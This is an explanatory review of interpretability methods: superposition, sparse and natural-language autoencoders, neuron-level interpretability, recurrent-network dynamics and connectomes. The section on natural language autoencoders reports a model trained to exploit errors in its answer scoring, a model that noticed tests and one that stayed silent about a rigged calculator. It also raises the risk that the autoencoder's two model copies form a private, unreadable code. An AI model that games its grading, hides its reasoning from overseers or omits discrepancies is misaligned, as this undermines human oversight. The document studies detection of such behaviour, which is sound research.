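Mixed selectivity combines variables from one task, but researchers studying the image classifier InceptionV1 found a unit that responded to two seemingly unrelated things, cats' faces and the fronts of cars. They called such units polysemantic. The leading explanation became superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in its activity space.

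In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to show this happening. Each network squeezes a list x of features into a smaller number of units h, then tries to restore the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = relu(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimise Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

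Take three features and two units, with b at zero. The network can give the features directions 120° apart, namely (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). The first unit now responds to all three features and the second unit to two of them, so neither unit stands for any one feature. Each direction also points partly against the other two, which causes interference:

| Features present | Activity h | Wᵀh | Restored list |
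|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (½, 0.87) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network reconstructs a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, because ReLU removes the negative interference. When two features occur together, the network reconstructs each at half strength, and when three occur together, they cancel out.

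Whether this overlapping scheme is worth using depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.00015. A network that gave two features a unit each and always left out the third would have an error of 0.01, more than 60 times as large. If each feature is present half the time, the overlapping scheme has the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.5. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks likewise switched to superposition when features became sparse, meaning rarely present.

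*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic units do not by themselves show superposition. Suppose two units carry two features as h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both units are polysemantic because the features are not aligned with individual units, but there are no more features than units, and (h₁ + h₂)/2 recovers the first feature exactly.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) measured how widely language models spread features across neurons. It trained linear classifiers to detect each feature using only k neurons, and varied k. If a classifier detects French text as well with one neuron as with a hundred, the feature is concentrated. Some features in the middle layers appeared to have dedicated neurons, while early layers seemed to represent many features through combinations of polysemantic neurons.

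### Taking the mixture apart

If activity is a sum of a few overlapping features, researchers can try to recover them with dictionary learning, which searches for a set of directions that can explain each pattern of activity using only a few directions at a time. One way to do this is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the network under study.

Its encoder takes a list h of activations and computes a much longer list z, with one entry for each candidate feature:

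z = relu(W₁h + b₁)

Most entries should be zero, which makes z a sparse code. A decoder then rebuilds the activity as a weighted sum of directions, which are the columns of W₂:

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix the length of the columns of W₂, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and stretching the columns to compensate.

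The penalty is needed because different codes can rebuild the same activity. When the first two features of the toy network are present, the activity is (½, 0.87). The code (1, 1, 0) rebuilds this exactly, but so does (2, 2, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. The penalty is 2λ for the first code and 5λ for the second, so it favors the first, which is correct.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had used a sparse autoencoder to split the 512 neurons of a very small language model into thousands of features. Many of these features, such as those for DNA sequences and legal language, looked far more coherent than the neurons did.

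A single-step encoder that uses the toy network's own directions would return (½, ½, 0) because of the same interference as before. Subtracting what the code already explains, encoding the remainder and adding the result to the code raises the first two features to ¾. Repeating this raises them to ⅞, and so on towards 1. In 2025, Bahareh Tolooshams, Demba Ba and colleagues published a method in *Neuron* called DUNL (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning), which uses a network whose layers each make one such correction. They applied it to brain recordings.

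DUNL takes apart a single neuron's activity over time, where the sparse autoencoder takes apart many units at one moment. It treats the firing rate as a sum of a few response shapes, each of which starts at certain times with a certain strength:

rate(t) = φ(b + Σₖ Σⱼ xₖⱼ·sₖ(t − tₖⱼ))

The shapes sₖ are the dictionary, and the strengths xₖⱼ at the times tₖⱼ are the sparse code. This method, DUNL, separated salience from value in the dopamine neurons that Ba described. The response to salience comes first, but the response to value overlaps with it, and averaging over trials blurs them together. DUNL separated them on single trials. Tolooshams and colleagues also used it to detect whisker movements from activity in the thalamus, a relay on the way to the cortex, and to sort the varied responses of neurons in the striatum and in the piriform cortex, which processes smell.

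The most serious known fault of dictionary learning is that the dictionary is not unique. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large sparse autoencoders on the same language model and data with different random starting weights, and found that only about 30% of the features matched. A larger dictionary also often splits one feature into several narrower ones, and there is no obvious size at which the splitting should stop. If the features were simply present in the activity, like the three in the toy network, different runs should agree much more.

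The autoencoder also doesn't name the features it finds, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what they have in common. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how labels that seemed precise turned out not to fit on closer inspection. A feature labelled "God" might also be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring passage, or on text with no evident connection to religion.

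### Translating activity into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that produces the words directly. The natural language autoencoder, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, keeps the plan of encoding and rebuilding but uses a paragraph of English as the code. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

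‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR stands for the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary error correction. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

The formula doesn't require z to be readable, so the two copies of the model could in principle develop a private code. Some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on text summaries written by another model. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning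 of the words.

The descriptions helped the researchers form hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the user's message referred to vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in their original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.

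But the verbalizer also makes things up. Given text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring words. These checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Reading the text can't verify a claim that the model "suspects a test", and it would not be surprising if the verbalizer made up claims of this kind too.

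Their best answer to this worry was to vary how much a situation resembled a test and see whether the descriptions changed too. References to being tested appeared in the descriptions for 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations. They appeared for more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own output. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. The measure therefore tracks something about the model's activity, though a rate of 20% does not mean the model assigns a 20% chance to being in a test.

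A harder problem is that the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes. In one trial, automated investigators had to find the hidden objective of a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the scoring of its answers. Investigators using the new method could succeed without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. However, the verbalizer was a copy of this model and had inherited knowledge of those errors in its weights, so some of what it wrote may have come from there and not from the activation it was given. This is a serious problem for establishing what a particular pattern of activity contains, though it hardly matters for finding the hidden objective.

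### Are the units clean after all?

Sparse autoencoders and verbalizers are both based on the premise that individual units are a poor place to look. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped make the cat-and-car unit famous, disputed this premise in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples.

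Cammarata looked again at the images that excite the cat-and-car unit and saw that they share a V shape. Fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also excite the unit, while round shapes suppress it. The V shape is a better description than "cats and cars" because it helps predict which other images should excite the unit and which should not. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the unit still detects both cats and cars, with the V as their common element.

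Cammarata's general explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a unit acquires related meanings the way a branch grows smaller branches. One unit in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the unit polysemantic. Another unit seemed to respond to "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali, but when Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr". Superposition predicts that unrelated things share a unit because they rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalization predicts that a series of resemblances, possibly long, connects the things a unit responds to.

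Almost no unit in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable, which Cammarata attributes to the network's architecture. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret.

The figures for language models drew the most attention:

| Model and date | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | An automatic description predicted over half the variance in activity | 1.7% |
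| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Preliminary audit of neuron "poles" | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

The GPT-2 XL shares come from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and the Qwen figure comes from the essay as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron with one meaning when positive and another when negative can still count as two successes. In the Qwen audit, about another 7% of poles had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

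Mowshowitz rightly objects that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison, because both the models and the tests differ. "Responds to V shapes" can be a fair summary of a unit's main job but still predict its activity poorly if it doesn't specify how strongly the unit will respond to a particular fox. That description would fail the 2023 test but pass the 2026 one.

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports a related complaint from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", thought its definition of a single meaning was too loose, and considered several of its examples still polysemantic. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also doubts that knowing each unit's role would guarantee a complete picture, because a unit for pointed objects might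 be part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with a unit for socks.

People who are determined to find a common theme often can, so looser definitions need stricter tests. The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and then tested those descriptions, for example by using them to simulate a neuron's activity or to write new inputs that should excite it. It also compared neurons with random directions in the same space, which is the right control because a clever enough describer might find themes in those too. The paper concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and concisely describable. One example is a neuron for Colorado that also, rarely, responds to "tornado".

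Neurons' outputs provide further evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The difference between inputs and outputs also explains how *NeuronScope* (2026), which groups the inputs that activate a neuron by meaning, can divide a neuron that Cammarata would count as having one job. The count depends on whether one examines the neuron's inputs or outputs and on how finely one divides meanings.

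The evidence since October favours Cammarata on whether units have roles that people can describe, but superposition may still be present. The neurons of GPT-2 XL all write into a shared list of 1,600 numbers that passes from layer to layer, and at most 1,600 directions in that space can be free of overlap. If most of the model's 307,200 neurons have their own meanings, those meanings must overlap heavily in the shared list. A network can therefore have both units with clear roles and superposed activity, so anyone who reads the shared list still needs a way to separate the overlapping meanings.

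### What the network does with it

Suppose a population of neurons encodes two numbers, a and b, and the network outputs only a. A decoder can recover b perfectly, even though b has no effect on what the network does.

Flexible decoders make the problem worse. A sufficiently powerful one could identify the object in front of an animal from the activity of the light-sensitive cells in its eyes, since everything the animal sees passes through them. But the recognition would happen in the decoder rather than in those cells. This is a good reason to prefer linear decoders. If a weighted sum is enough to recover a variable, a single downstream neuron could recover it in one step, although this doesn't show that any neuron does.

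When monkeys made mistakes in Rigotti and colleagues' study, the researchers could still decode from neural activity which pictures the animals had seen. But the activity had lower dimensionality on those trials, so a linear readout could draw fewer distinctions. Someone who tested only for memory of the pictures would have missed this difference.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same gap in a language model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the calculator. An attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature influences the output, showed that features for both endings, 91 and 92, were active when the model wrote its reply. Both answers could therefore be decoded,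 but the features for 91 had more influence on the output.

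## How does activity that changes over time carry out a computation?

Most decoders and sparse autoencoders analyze one moment of activity at a time, but many computations take longer. In one task, a monkey watches noisy dots for three quarters of a second and then reports which way most of them moved. To do this, it has to add up what it saw over that time, and a single snapshot of its neurons can't show that process.

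In the dynamical account, a computation is a path through state space, where each point is one pattern of activity across all units. A network of 1,000 units has a state space with 1,000 axes. For a given input x, the continuous-time recurrent equation, τ dh/dt = −h + Wφ(h) + Ux + b, gives the activity's velocity at every point. An input changes the activity, the recurrent connections change it further, and the output depends on where it goes. In Hopfield's memory, for example, the network starts at a damaged pattern and moves to the stored one.

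We can't draw a map of velocities in 1,000 dimensions, and plotting a few of the paths that activity takes doesn't explain why it takes them. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) proposed studying the states where activity nearly stops changing, because near them even a complicated network behaves like a simple linear one.

### Finding where activity stops

Write the velocity as dh/dt = F(h) and define

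q(h) = ½|F(h)|²

This is half the squared speed, so it is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. Sussillo and Barak started from states that a trained network had visited during its task. From each one, they kept the weights fixed and adjusted h in small steps that lowered q. If q reaches zero, within rounding error, the search has found a fixed point. If q stops at a small positive value, the search has found a slow point, where activity still changes, but slowly.

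Running the network until it settles would be easier, but it finds only stable fixed points. It misses saddles, which draw activity in from some directions and expel it along others, like a mountain pass between two valleys. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables:

da/dt = (1 − a²)b,  db/dt = a/2 − b

Both right-hand sides are zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). At (½, ½) the velocity is (0.375, −0.25), so q is about 0.10. Activity from almost any starting point ends at (1, ½) or (−1, −½). Someone who only ran the system would therefore probably never see (0, 0), but a search that lowers q can reach it.

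The next step is to work out how activity behaves near each point. A small displacement ε from a fixed point approximately obeys

dε/dt = Jε

The Jacobian J is a table whose entry Jᵢⱼ gives the effect of a small change in unit j on the velocity of unit i. In the recurrent network, Jᵢⱼ is Wᵢⱼφ′(hⱼ)/τ, minus 1/τ if i and j are the same unit, where φ′ is the slope of φ. A displacement along an eigenvector of J only grows or shrinks, in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue.

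| Eigenvalue λ | What a small displacement does | What a network can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Well below zero | Dies away in a time of about 1/\|λ\| | Removing noise |
| Close to zero | Stays | Storing a quantity |
| Above zero | Grows | Committing to one of two outcomes |
| Complex (a pair) | Circles while it grows or shrinks | Producing a rhythm |

In the two-variable system, both eigenvalues at (1, ½) are −1, so activity returns to this point after any small push. At (0, 0) the eigenvalues are −1.37 and 0.37, so activity approaches the point along one direction and leaves along the other. The side on which it leaves determines where it ends up.

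### A network that remembers three bits

Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units with three input channels. Each channel carried only occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and each of the three outputs had to hold the sign of the latest pulse in its matching input channel. The network therefore needed 2³ = 8 memories.

Searches from 600 states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The memories can be pictured as the corners of a cube, where changing one bit means moving along an edge. The saddles lie between the memories they connect. To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak varied the size of a pulse that should flip one bit. As they increased it, the activity passed closer to a saddle, until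 it crossed over and settled in the new memory. The saddle acts as a threshold, so a pulse that is too small doesn't change the memory.

Nobody designed this arrangement. It has more saddles than the 12 edges of a cube, and Sussillo and Barak note that hand-built memory networks lack these redundant saddles.

Another of their networks, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each input it had a different fixed point, at the centre of the loop that the activity traced. Each point had one pair of unstable, complex eigenvalues. Their imaginary part sets how fast the activity circles, and it closely matched the required frequency. These points did not exist when the input was off. An analyst who leaves out the input, or uses the wrong one, will therefore study the fixed points of a different system.

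A third network, with 100 units, had to report the average of the last two pulses it had received, so it had to hold two continuous quantities. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Activity drifted along the sheet over 1,000 seconds, but a trial lasted only about 30 seconds, so the drift hardly mattered. A search for exact fixed points alone would have found two and missed the sheet that held the memory.

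### A line attractor worked out by hand

The simplest memory of this kind stores one quantity as a position on a line. In a linear network, where φ(h) = h, we can derive it from the weights. Let

W = m nᵀ/N, so that Wᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ/N

Here m and n are lists of N numbers, one for each unit. Such a table of weights has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of m. Whatever the activity, the recurrent input Wh therefore points along m, with a strength of

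κ = (1/N) Σ nⱼhⱼ

If I is the list of outside inputs, the network obeys

τ dh/dt = −h + mκ + I

Multiplying the equation for each unit i by nᵢ/N and adding them all up gives

τ dκ/dt = −(1 − ρ)κ + (1/N) Σ nᵢIᵢ, with ρ = (1/N) Σ nᵢmᵢ

N equations have become one. The number ρ is the overlap between m and n. Without input, κ decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − ρ), the time it takes to fall to 37% of its starting value. For units with τ = 100 ms:

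| Overlap ρ | Time constant of κ | Share of κ left after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 ms | 0.005% |
| 0.9 | 1 second | 37% |
| 1 | Infinite | 100% |

With an overlap of 1, the units' feedback exactly replaces the activity that leaks away, so every multiple of m is a fixed point. These points form a line attractor. Activity pushed off the line returns to it within a few hundred milliseconds, to its old position if the push left κ unchanged and to a shifted one otherwise. The network also adds up its input over time, because dκ/dt now depends only on the input. The network therefore stores a quantity determined by n in a pattern of activity determined by m.

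The weakness of this design is its need for precision. With an overlap of 0.99 the memory fades with a time constant of 10 seconds, and with 1.01 it grows just as fast. A nonlinearity can stop the growth. Suppose φ is tanh, every mᵢ is 1 and every nᵢ is 2. If all units start at the same level s, then

τ ds/dt = −s + 2·tanh(s)

This has an unstable fixed point at 0 and stable ones near 1.92 and −1.92. The line has become a one-bit memory with a threshold at 0, a small version of the three-bit network.

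In low-rank models, the dynamics can thus be derived from the connections. Fixed-point analysis finds a trained network's fixed points numerically, but it does not show which connections produced them. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) generalises the derivation to nonlinear networks whose units fall into several populations. Without input, a network of rank R reduces to R collective variables, and with enough populations it can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) adds a low-rank part to random connections, which by themselves allow only a limited range of computations. The three-bit network had much the same form. Training changed only the weights to its three outputs, but because those outputs fed back into the network, this amounted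 to a rank-three change in the recurrent connections.

But trained networks usually have weights of full rank, and what a low-rank description leaves out can matter. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained networks to find a reward on a virtual track by estimating how far they had moved. The researchers then split the recurrent weights into a sum of rank-one parts, ordered from strongest to weakest. The two strongest parts carried most of the information about location, and the five strongest were enough to earn over 75% of the rewards, but the network needed at least 224 to earn more than 99%. Even 128 parts were not enough when the network moved at half the usual speeds and no cue marked the reward.

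Hawes and Nolan traced the difference to error correction. A sudden change of speed caused an error in the estimate of location, which the full network corrected on the next time step but a network reduced to two parts did not. A low-rank model can therefore correctly describe how a network represents location but omit what keeps the representation accurate.

### Counting words along a line

A line attractor can also appear in a network that performs a practical task. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to read reviews word by word and judge whether they were positive or negative (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*). They used four network designs and three collections of reviews. Their main example, trained on Yelp reviews, is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what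 information it keeps.

Two or three directions captured about 90% of the variance in this network's activity. Its roughly 500 approximate fixed points lay along a nearly straight curve in the direction the output read. "Amazing" pushed the activity towards one end and "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

The network updates once per word, and each update multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ. A perfect memory therefore has λ = 1, not 0 as in continuous time. The time constant, in words, is 1/|ln|λ||. It was about 1,000 words for the slowest direction and about 100 for the next two. A typical Yelp review has 175 words, so by the end about 84% of the first word's effect remains along the slowest direction, and 17% remains along a direction with a time constant of 100 words.

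If a word arrives k steps before the end, its contribution along the slowest direction is approximately

λᵏ · r · (ℓᵀJᵢₙx)

Here x encodes the word and Jᵢₙ converts it into an immediate change in activity. The vectors ℓ and r play the same roles as n and m in the rank-one network. ℓ measures how much of the change the network keeps, and r is the direction in which it keeps it. The quantity in brackets was positive for positive words, negative for negative words and near zero for neutral ones. In nearly every case, then, the networks mainly counted positive and negative words.

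Accuracy scores support this. On Yelp reviews, a simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4%, close to the LSTM's 95.1%. On IMDB film reviews it scored 88.5%, better than all four recurrent networks. Counting does not explain the LSTM's lead on Yelp, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that an undiscovered mechanism handles phrases such as "not bad".

### How far the linear picture holds

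Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tested how well a linear approximation could replace the network. The approximation around the nearest fixed point predicted the network's next state with an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over many steps and the predicted path diverged from the real one, so the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. However, a linear model trained on the task from the start was only about 3% worse than the LSTM.

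A linear approximation around a fixed point is accurate only near that point. *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020) uses the example dx/dt = sin x, which has an unstable fixed point at 0 and a stable one at π. Near 0, the linear approximation is dx/dt = x. Starting from 0.1, it predicts 0.27 after one unit of time, which is correct. After five units it predicts 14.8, but the true value is 2.9 and will never pass π.

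Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, point out two further problems. It is often unclear which fixed point to linearise around. The theorem that justifies linearisation also applies only where no eigenvalue has a real part of zero, which excludes a perfect line attractor, although they report that this restriction has caused little trouble in practice.

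One remedy is to train the recurrent network together with a system that switches between linear approximations, and with another network that learns the point around which to make each approximation. The switching system can then follow whole paths without the usual build-up of error. However, the extra training terms push the recurrent network towards dynamics that linear approximations capture well. The method is therefore useful for building a network to analyse, but it doesn't explain one that has already been trained.

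### Choosing between colour and motion

The best-known application to an animal's brain is *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Two macaques watched a cloud of red and green dots moving left and right. A cue indicated whether to judge the main colour or the main direction, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers. The researchers analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 recordings that combined several neurons, all from in or near the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements.

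Individual neurons responded to mixtures of choice, motion, colour and context, as is usual in this region. Mante and colleagues kept the 12 directions in which the population's activity varied most, then used regression to find one axis within them for each of these four variables. During a trial, the activity moved gradually along the choice axis, as expected if the brain was adding up evidence. The motion and colour signals also moved it along their own axes, in proportion to their strength.

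Strong motion pushed the activity in this area further when it was irrelevant than moderate motion did when it was relevant, although only the moderate motion had much effect on the monkey's choice. This argued against the idea that the brain filters out irrelevant information before it reaches this area. The axes also did not turn much between contexts, which argued against two other explanations. In monkey F, the pattern for colour resembled the pattern for choice, so Mante and colleagues could not rule out early filtering for that monkey's colour judgements.

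Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task without specifying how to solve it, and analysed its fixed points. In each context, these points formed an approximate line attractor with a stable point at each end, one for each choice. The context determined which input moved the activity along the line.

A two-unit network can show how this is possible. Motion drives unit 1, colour drives unit 2, and every recurrent weight, including each unit's weight onto itself, is 1. This is a rank-one network with m = (1, 1) and n = (2, 2). In the motion context, a strong inhibitory signal keeps unit 2 silent, so the slope of its response is zero and changes in its input don't affect unit 1. The Jacobian contains the products Wᵢⱼφ′(hⱼ), so the effective n becomes (2, 0), while m stays the same. The overlap between m and the effective n is 1, so the network has a line attractor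 along (1, 1).

| Pulse in the motion context | Change in h just after the pulse | Change in h after the activity settles |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Colour | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both pulses initially move the activity equally far in the direction of the line. The recurrent connections then build up the motion pulse's effect and erase the colour pulse's. If the context signal silences unit 1 instead, the line keeps its direction but the network stores colour.

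Mante and colleagues use the term "selection vector" for the counterpart of the effective n. In their trained network, it was strongly aligned with the relevant input and at right angles to the irrelevant one along the whole of each line. The network reproduced most features of the recordings. The one clear exception was that the sideways deflections faded before the dots disappeared in the monkeys but not in the network.

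### One set of recordings, several mechanisms

In the two-unit network, the selection vector turned because inhibition silenced the colour unit, so "the selection vector turned" and "context inhibited the irrelevant input" describe the same event. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) argue that something similar is true of much larger networks, and possibly of the monkeys.

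They model the activity y of many units as a mixture of a few nodes x that form a small circuit:

y = Qx,  dx/dt = −x + f(wx + vu)

Here u is the task input, v contains the weights from the input to the nodes, f is ReLU, and w contains the weights of the connections between nodes. The matrix Q specifies how each node's activity is spread across the units. The fit adjusts v, w and Q so that the small circuit reproduces the recorded activity and performs the task.

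A circuit of eight nodes explained 96% of the variance in the activity of a trained network of 50 units. In the fitted circuit, the node for the motion context inhibited the colour nodes, and the node for the colour context inhibited the motion nodes. Langdon and Engel checked this circuit against the network's weights W, which the fit had not used. If the circuit is correct, QᵀWQ should equal the circuit's weights w, and the two had a correlation of 0.89. Weakening the corresponding pattern of inhibition in the full network made it sensitive to colour when it should have judged motion, as the circuit predicted. Langdon and Engel also found the selection vector in their networks and concluded that it is a local linear description of this inhibition.

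The same analysis of the monkey recordings found that the brain did suppress irrelevant colour and motion, contrary to the original report. When Langdon and Engel removed the connections between nodes from the model, most of the suppression disappeared. The same data can therefore support either finding, depending on the model. A test on the trained network helps explain why. An axis chosen to decode motion as well as possible showed no suppression, but pushing activity along it barely affected the network's choices. Pushing activity along the fitted circuit's motion axis did affect them.

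Nobody has made that test in these monkeys. The best available substitute is an analysis of their mistakes. On trials where colour and motion called for different answers, irrelevant information was suppressed less when the monkey answered wrongly, which supports inhibition. But the fitted directions accounted for only 11% and 7% of the variance in the two monkeys' activity, so much of that activity could reflect other processes.

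Other models also fit prefrontal activity. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted linear dynamical systems to prefrontal responses and found two mechanisms that performed equally well, one in which the recurrent dynamics changed with context and one in which the inputs changed slightly. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) found an early phase of straightforward accumulation followed by a phase of rotating activity. A single line attractor does not produce this rotation.

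The recordings show that activity in this area carries irrelevant as well as relevant evidence, at least for motion, but not where the brain selects the relevant evidence. To find out, experimenters would have to measure the inputs, or disturb the activity and watch how it recovers, as others have done with suspected attractors in mice.

### Fitting the dynamics to the recordings

Mante and colleagues trained a network on the monkeys' task and then compared it with the monkeys. Newer methods, like Langdon and Engel's, fit a dynamical model directly to the recordings. *JEDI* (Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues, 2026) fits low-rank recurrent networks to recordings of many trials at once. A second network produces each trial's recurrent weights from a short list of numbers, so the model can capture what the trials have in common while letting their dynamics differ.

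Jamkhandi and colleagues first tested the method on simulated recordings from a network trained to remember a direction and later respond in that direction. After fitting 2,880 trials, they searched the inferred networks for fixed points and found an arrangement close to the true one, including an approximate ring of points for the remembered directions. The fly's sense of direction also appears to use a ring. In another simulation, of a network driven at different frequencies, the inferred eigenvalues tracked the frequency only if the fitted weights had low rank. The method's success therefore depends partly on assuming low rank, and the user has to choose the rank by hand.

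They then applied the method to the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for one of eight targets. While a monkey prepared to move, most of the inferred eigenvalues indicated stable dynamics, and those that stood out lay along the real axis, which is consistent with activity that ramps up. During the movement, groups of eigenvalues lay near the border between stability and instability. The inferred stable fixed points clustered by reach direction, and the activity arrived at them as the reach ended.

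No one knows the true fixed points of a monkey's motor cortex, so the simulations are the main reason to trust this result. But they don't test the effect of input from unrecorded areas, which is an important gap. Motor cortex receives signals from many such areas, and the fitted networks have no outside input. If another area steers the activity towards a target, the method can only fit that activity by giving the recorded neurons different connections on different trials. The inferred fixed point would then describe the combined effect of motor cortex and its inputs, but the model would attribute it to motor cortex alone.

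## Can a brain's computation be read from its wiring?

A map of a brain's real connections can rule out some of the models that fit its recordings. To make such a map, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and follow each neuron from slice to slice. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) cut one female fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, into 7,010 slices. Software traced the cells, and 155 people spent about 39 person-years correcting its mistakes.

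### What the map contains and omits

A connectome shows which neurons send signals to which others, and how many synapses join each pair. Researchers sort the neurons into cell types by their shapes and connections. Software can often predict a neuron's neurotransmitter from how its synapses look, which gives a clue to whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets.

In *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) review what a connectome leaves out. The number of synapses is only a rough guide to a connection's strength. Whether a connection excites or inhibits can also be uncertain, because in flies the effect of the chemical glutamate depends on the receptor it meets. Electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, are underrepresented. A connectome also lacks the neurons' time constants, the changes that learning makes to synapses, and the effects of neuromodulators,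 chemicals that alter how neurons respond.

Missing strengths can change what a circuit does even if it has only one neuron. Suppose a map shows a neuron with ten excitatory synapses onto itself, and its activity x follows

τ dx/dt = −x + tanh(g·x)

Here the gain g is the combined strength of the ten synapses. Activity stops changing when x = tanh(g·x). If each synapse contributes 0.05, g is 0.5 and the only solution is x = 0, so activity dies away. If each contributes 0.15, g is 1.5 and the neuron becomes a one-bit memory that settles near 0.86 or −0.86, even though its wiring is the same. The map doesn't show τ either, so we can't tell from it whether the neuron settles in milliseconds or in seconds.

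An animal can change its neurons' internal properties from moment to moment. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) models circuits that switch between rhythms when these properties change while the connections stay the same. It also points out that neurons with very different internal properties can behave identically in isolation and still respond differently to the same chemical change. Knowing the wiring and each neuron's normal behaviour would therefore not be enough to predict the new rhythm.

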